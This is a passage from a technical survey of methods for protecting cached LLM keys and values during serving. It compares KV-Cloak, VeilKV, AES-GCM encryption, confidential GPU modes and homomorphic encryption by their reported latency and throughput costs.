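| Recover | 37 ms | 494 ms | 50–52 ms |

For the shortest prompts, VeilKV recovered the cache faster than KV-Cloak. Recovery time usually matters more to the user than protection time, because the server must recover the cache before it can answer but can often protect it after sending the answer. If recovery time grows steadily with prompt length, the two schemes take equally long to recover the cache at about 65 tokens. For the longest prompts, VeilKV took about 12 times as long as KV-Cloak for protection and recovery combined.

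These times reflect the prototype more than encryption itself. From the midpoint of the shortest group to that of the longest, the cache grows by about 0.155 GB and the protection time by 452 ms, or about 2,900 ms per additional gigabyte. Recovery time grows at almost the same rate. Both are close to the AES result from Luo and colleagues and more than ten times slower than the lowest single-core speed Cao gives.

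Yi and colleagues attribute the extra time to cryptography on the CPU and copying to and from the GPU. But one core encrypting at 4 GB/s would need only 50 ms for the largest of these caches, and a 10 GB/s link could copy it in 20 ms. The rest of the extra time probably comes from the separate authentication step, the handling of many small blocks, and other overhead in unoptimised code. A version built on AES-GCM, which encrypts and authenticates in one pass, should be considerably faster. Using 16-bit caches would also halve the number of bytes to encrypt and copy.

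### What confidential GPUs cost

Since KV-Cloak relies on trusted hardware for the model's calculations, a service incurs the overhead of confidential computing whether it scrambles or encrypts the stored cache.

*The Serialized Bridge* found that a B300 GPU in confidential mode multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed, but copying data from the host to the GPU slowed from 55.48 to 11.26 GB/s. In this mode, the link is encrypted, and transfers from the same program wait for one another instead of running in parallel.

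Asad and Grunseid found a similar limit of about 10 GB/s on the B200. Extra processor threads did not help, because the current software handles the encryption for each GPU on a single core. The link carried 9.64 GB/s in transfers of 64 MB but only 1.86 GB/s in transfers of 64 KB, the size of a 16-token block in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B at 16-bit precision. A server should therefore gather many blocks before copying them. The 10 GB/s limit is still about 30 times the AES speed that Luo and colleagues measured.

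Confidential mode slowed restoring a stored cache the most. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that when a server reloaded 1.1 GiB of cache for each request, confidential mode raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 ms, or by 131%. The slower link explains only about 84 ms of the increase. The larger cause was vLLM's asynchronous scheduling, which prepares the next token while the server is still copying out the previous one. This normally saves time, but in confidential mode the small copies compete with the cache for the same link. Switching the feature off reduced the wait to 413 ms, 2% above the original 405 ms.

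On a 27-billion-parameter model without confidential mode, that setting reduced throughput from 4,522 to 4,153 tokens per second. In confidential mode, it raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104, which is still 9% below the speed with both off. Moving less data also helps. On a smaller Blackwell GPU in confidential mode, offloading only blocks that the server had seen at least twice reduced the wait from 1,615 to 544 ms.

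*The Serialized Bridge* comes from researchers at Phala, a confidential-computing company, and most of its figures are from single runs. Academic results are less favourable. *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026) found that, in confidential mode, requests could take up to 50% longer to answer when the cache was swapped out of the GPU and back than when it was recomputed. This is the worst case the paper reports, and changes to scheduling might reduce the delay. If such a slowdown were typical, there would be little reason to store caches outside a confidential GPU.

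Several papers measure how much confidential mode slows a service overall, including *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla, 2026) and *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues from TU Dresden and two companies, 2026).

| Study | GPU and software | Throughput overhead | Extra wait for first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid (company) | B200, well configured | 1–3% | |
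| Asad and Grunseid (company) | B200, poorly configured | 30–40% | |
| Park and Thans | vLLM | 1–13% | |
| Park and Thans | SGLang | 3–66% | |
| *OpenPcc* | H100, Llama-3 8B, vLLM | 3.8% (median) | 6.7% (median) |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% | 27.8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200, Llama-3.1-8B, TensorRT-LLM | 35–63% | 11–38% |

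(Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower speed. The table uses the normal speed.)

The results vary widely because confidential mode adds a delay to each command and each transfer, not to each calculation. Asad and Grunseid found that every command sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a test program that sent 181 commands for each token step, confidential mode made a step take 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the commands once and replayed them as a group, the step took only 4% longer. Large batches also help, because the GPU does more work per command. Schambach and colleagues generally measured the highest overhead with small batches and short inputs.

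A service can also avoid encrypting stored caches in software. Shi and colleagues expected encrypting such large caches to be slow, so their system, GIFT, moves them from the GPU into protected host memory that the serving software cannot read. The *OpenPcc* design wipes the cache before the answer leaves the machine. This leaves no cache to steal, but the server has to process the whole conversation again when the user sends another message.

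### Computing on an encrypted cache

Yi and colleagues mention two systems from 2026, CryptoGen and Cachemir, that apply homomorphic encryption to cached keys and values. CryptoGen combines it with secret sharing, and Cachemir uses fully homomorphic encryption. The approach remains far too slow for a chat service. *OpenPcc* gives about 0.2 tokens per second for THOR, a 2025 system that runs on a GPU, compared with 88 tokens per second for a single conversation on its own confidential server. The models may differ in size, but no plausible difference would make homomorphic encryption competitive.

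### The methods side by side

The latency overheads below were measured on different machines, so only the two rows from Yi and colleagues are directly comparable. Encryption at rest and confidential GPUs protect different things, and a service may need both.

| Method | What stays exposed | Security basis | Reported cost | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV-Cloak with fusion | Tokens in full blocks, if the attacker can submit prompts | Secret matrices, no proof; broken | 15.41 ms/GB | Luo and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B, PyTorch, large caches |
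| KV-Cloak without fusion | Same | Same | 32–33 ms to protect, 50–52 ms to recover | Yi and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B, A100, 32-bit caches, 32–767 tokens |
| VeilKV | Cache size; the cache while in use on the GPU | Standard cipher and authentication | 103–555 ms to protect, 37–494 ms to recover | Yi and colleagues: same as above, 16 processor threads |
| LMCache with AES-GCM | Caches on the GPU and in host memory; customer identifiers and content hashes | Standard authenticated encryption | 125–250 ms/GB per core, often hidden by storage delay | Cao: stated rate, no benchmark |
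| Confidential GPU | Any cache that leaves protected memory unencrypted | Trust in the chip makers | 1–13% of throughput with vLLM, 3–66% with SGLang | Park and Thans: AMD and Intel servers |
| Homomorphic encryption | Text length and timing | Hard mathematical problems | About 0.2 tokens per second | THOR on a GPU, as cited in *OpenPcc* |
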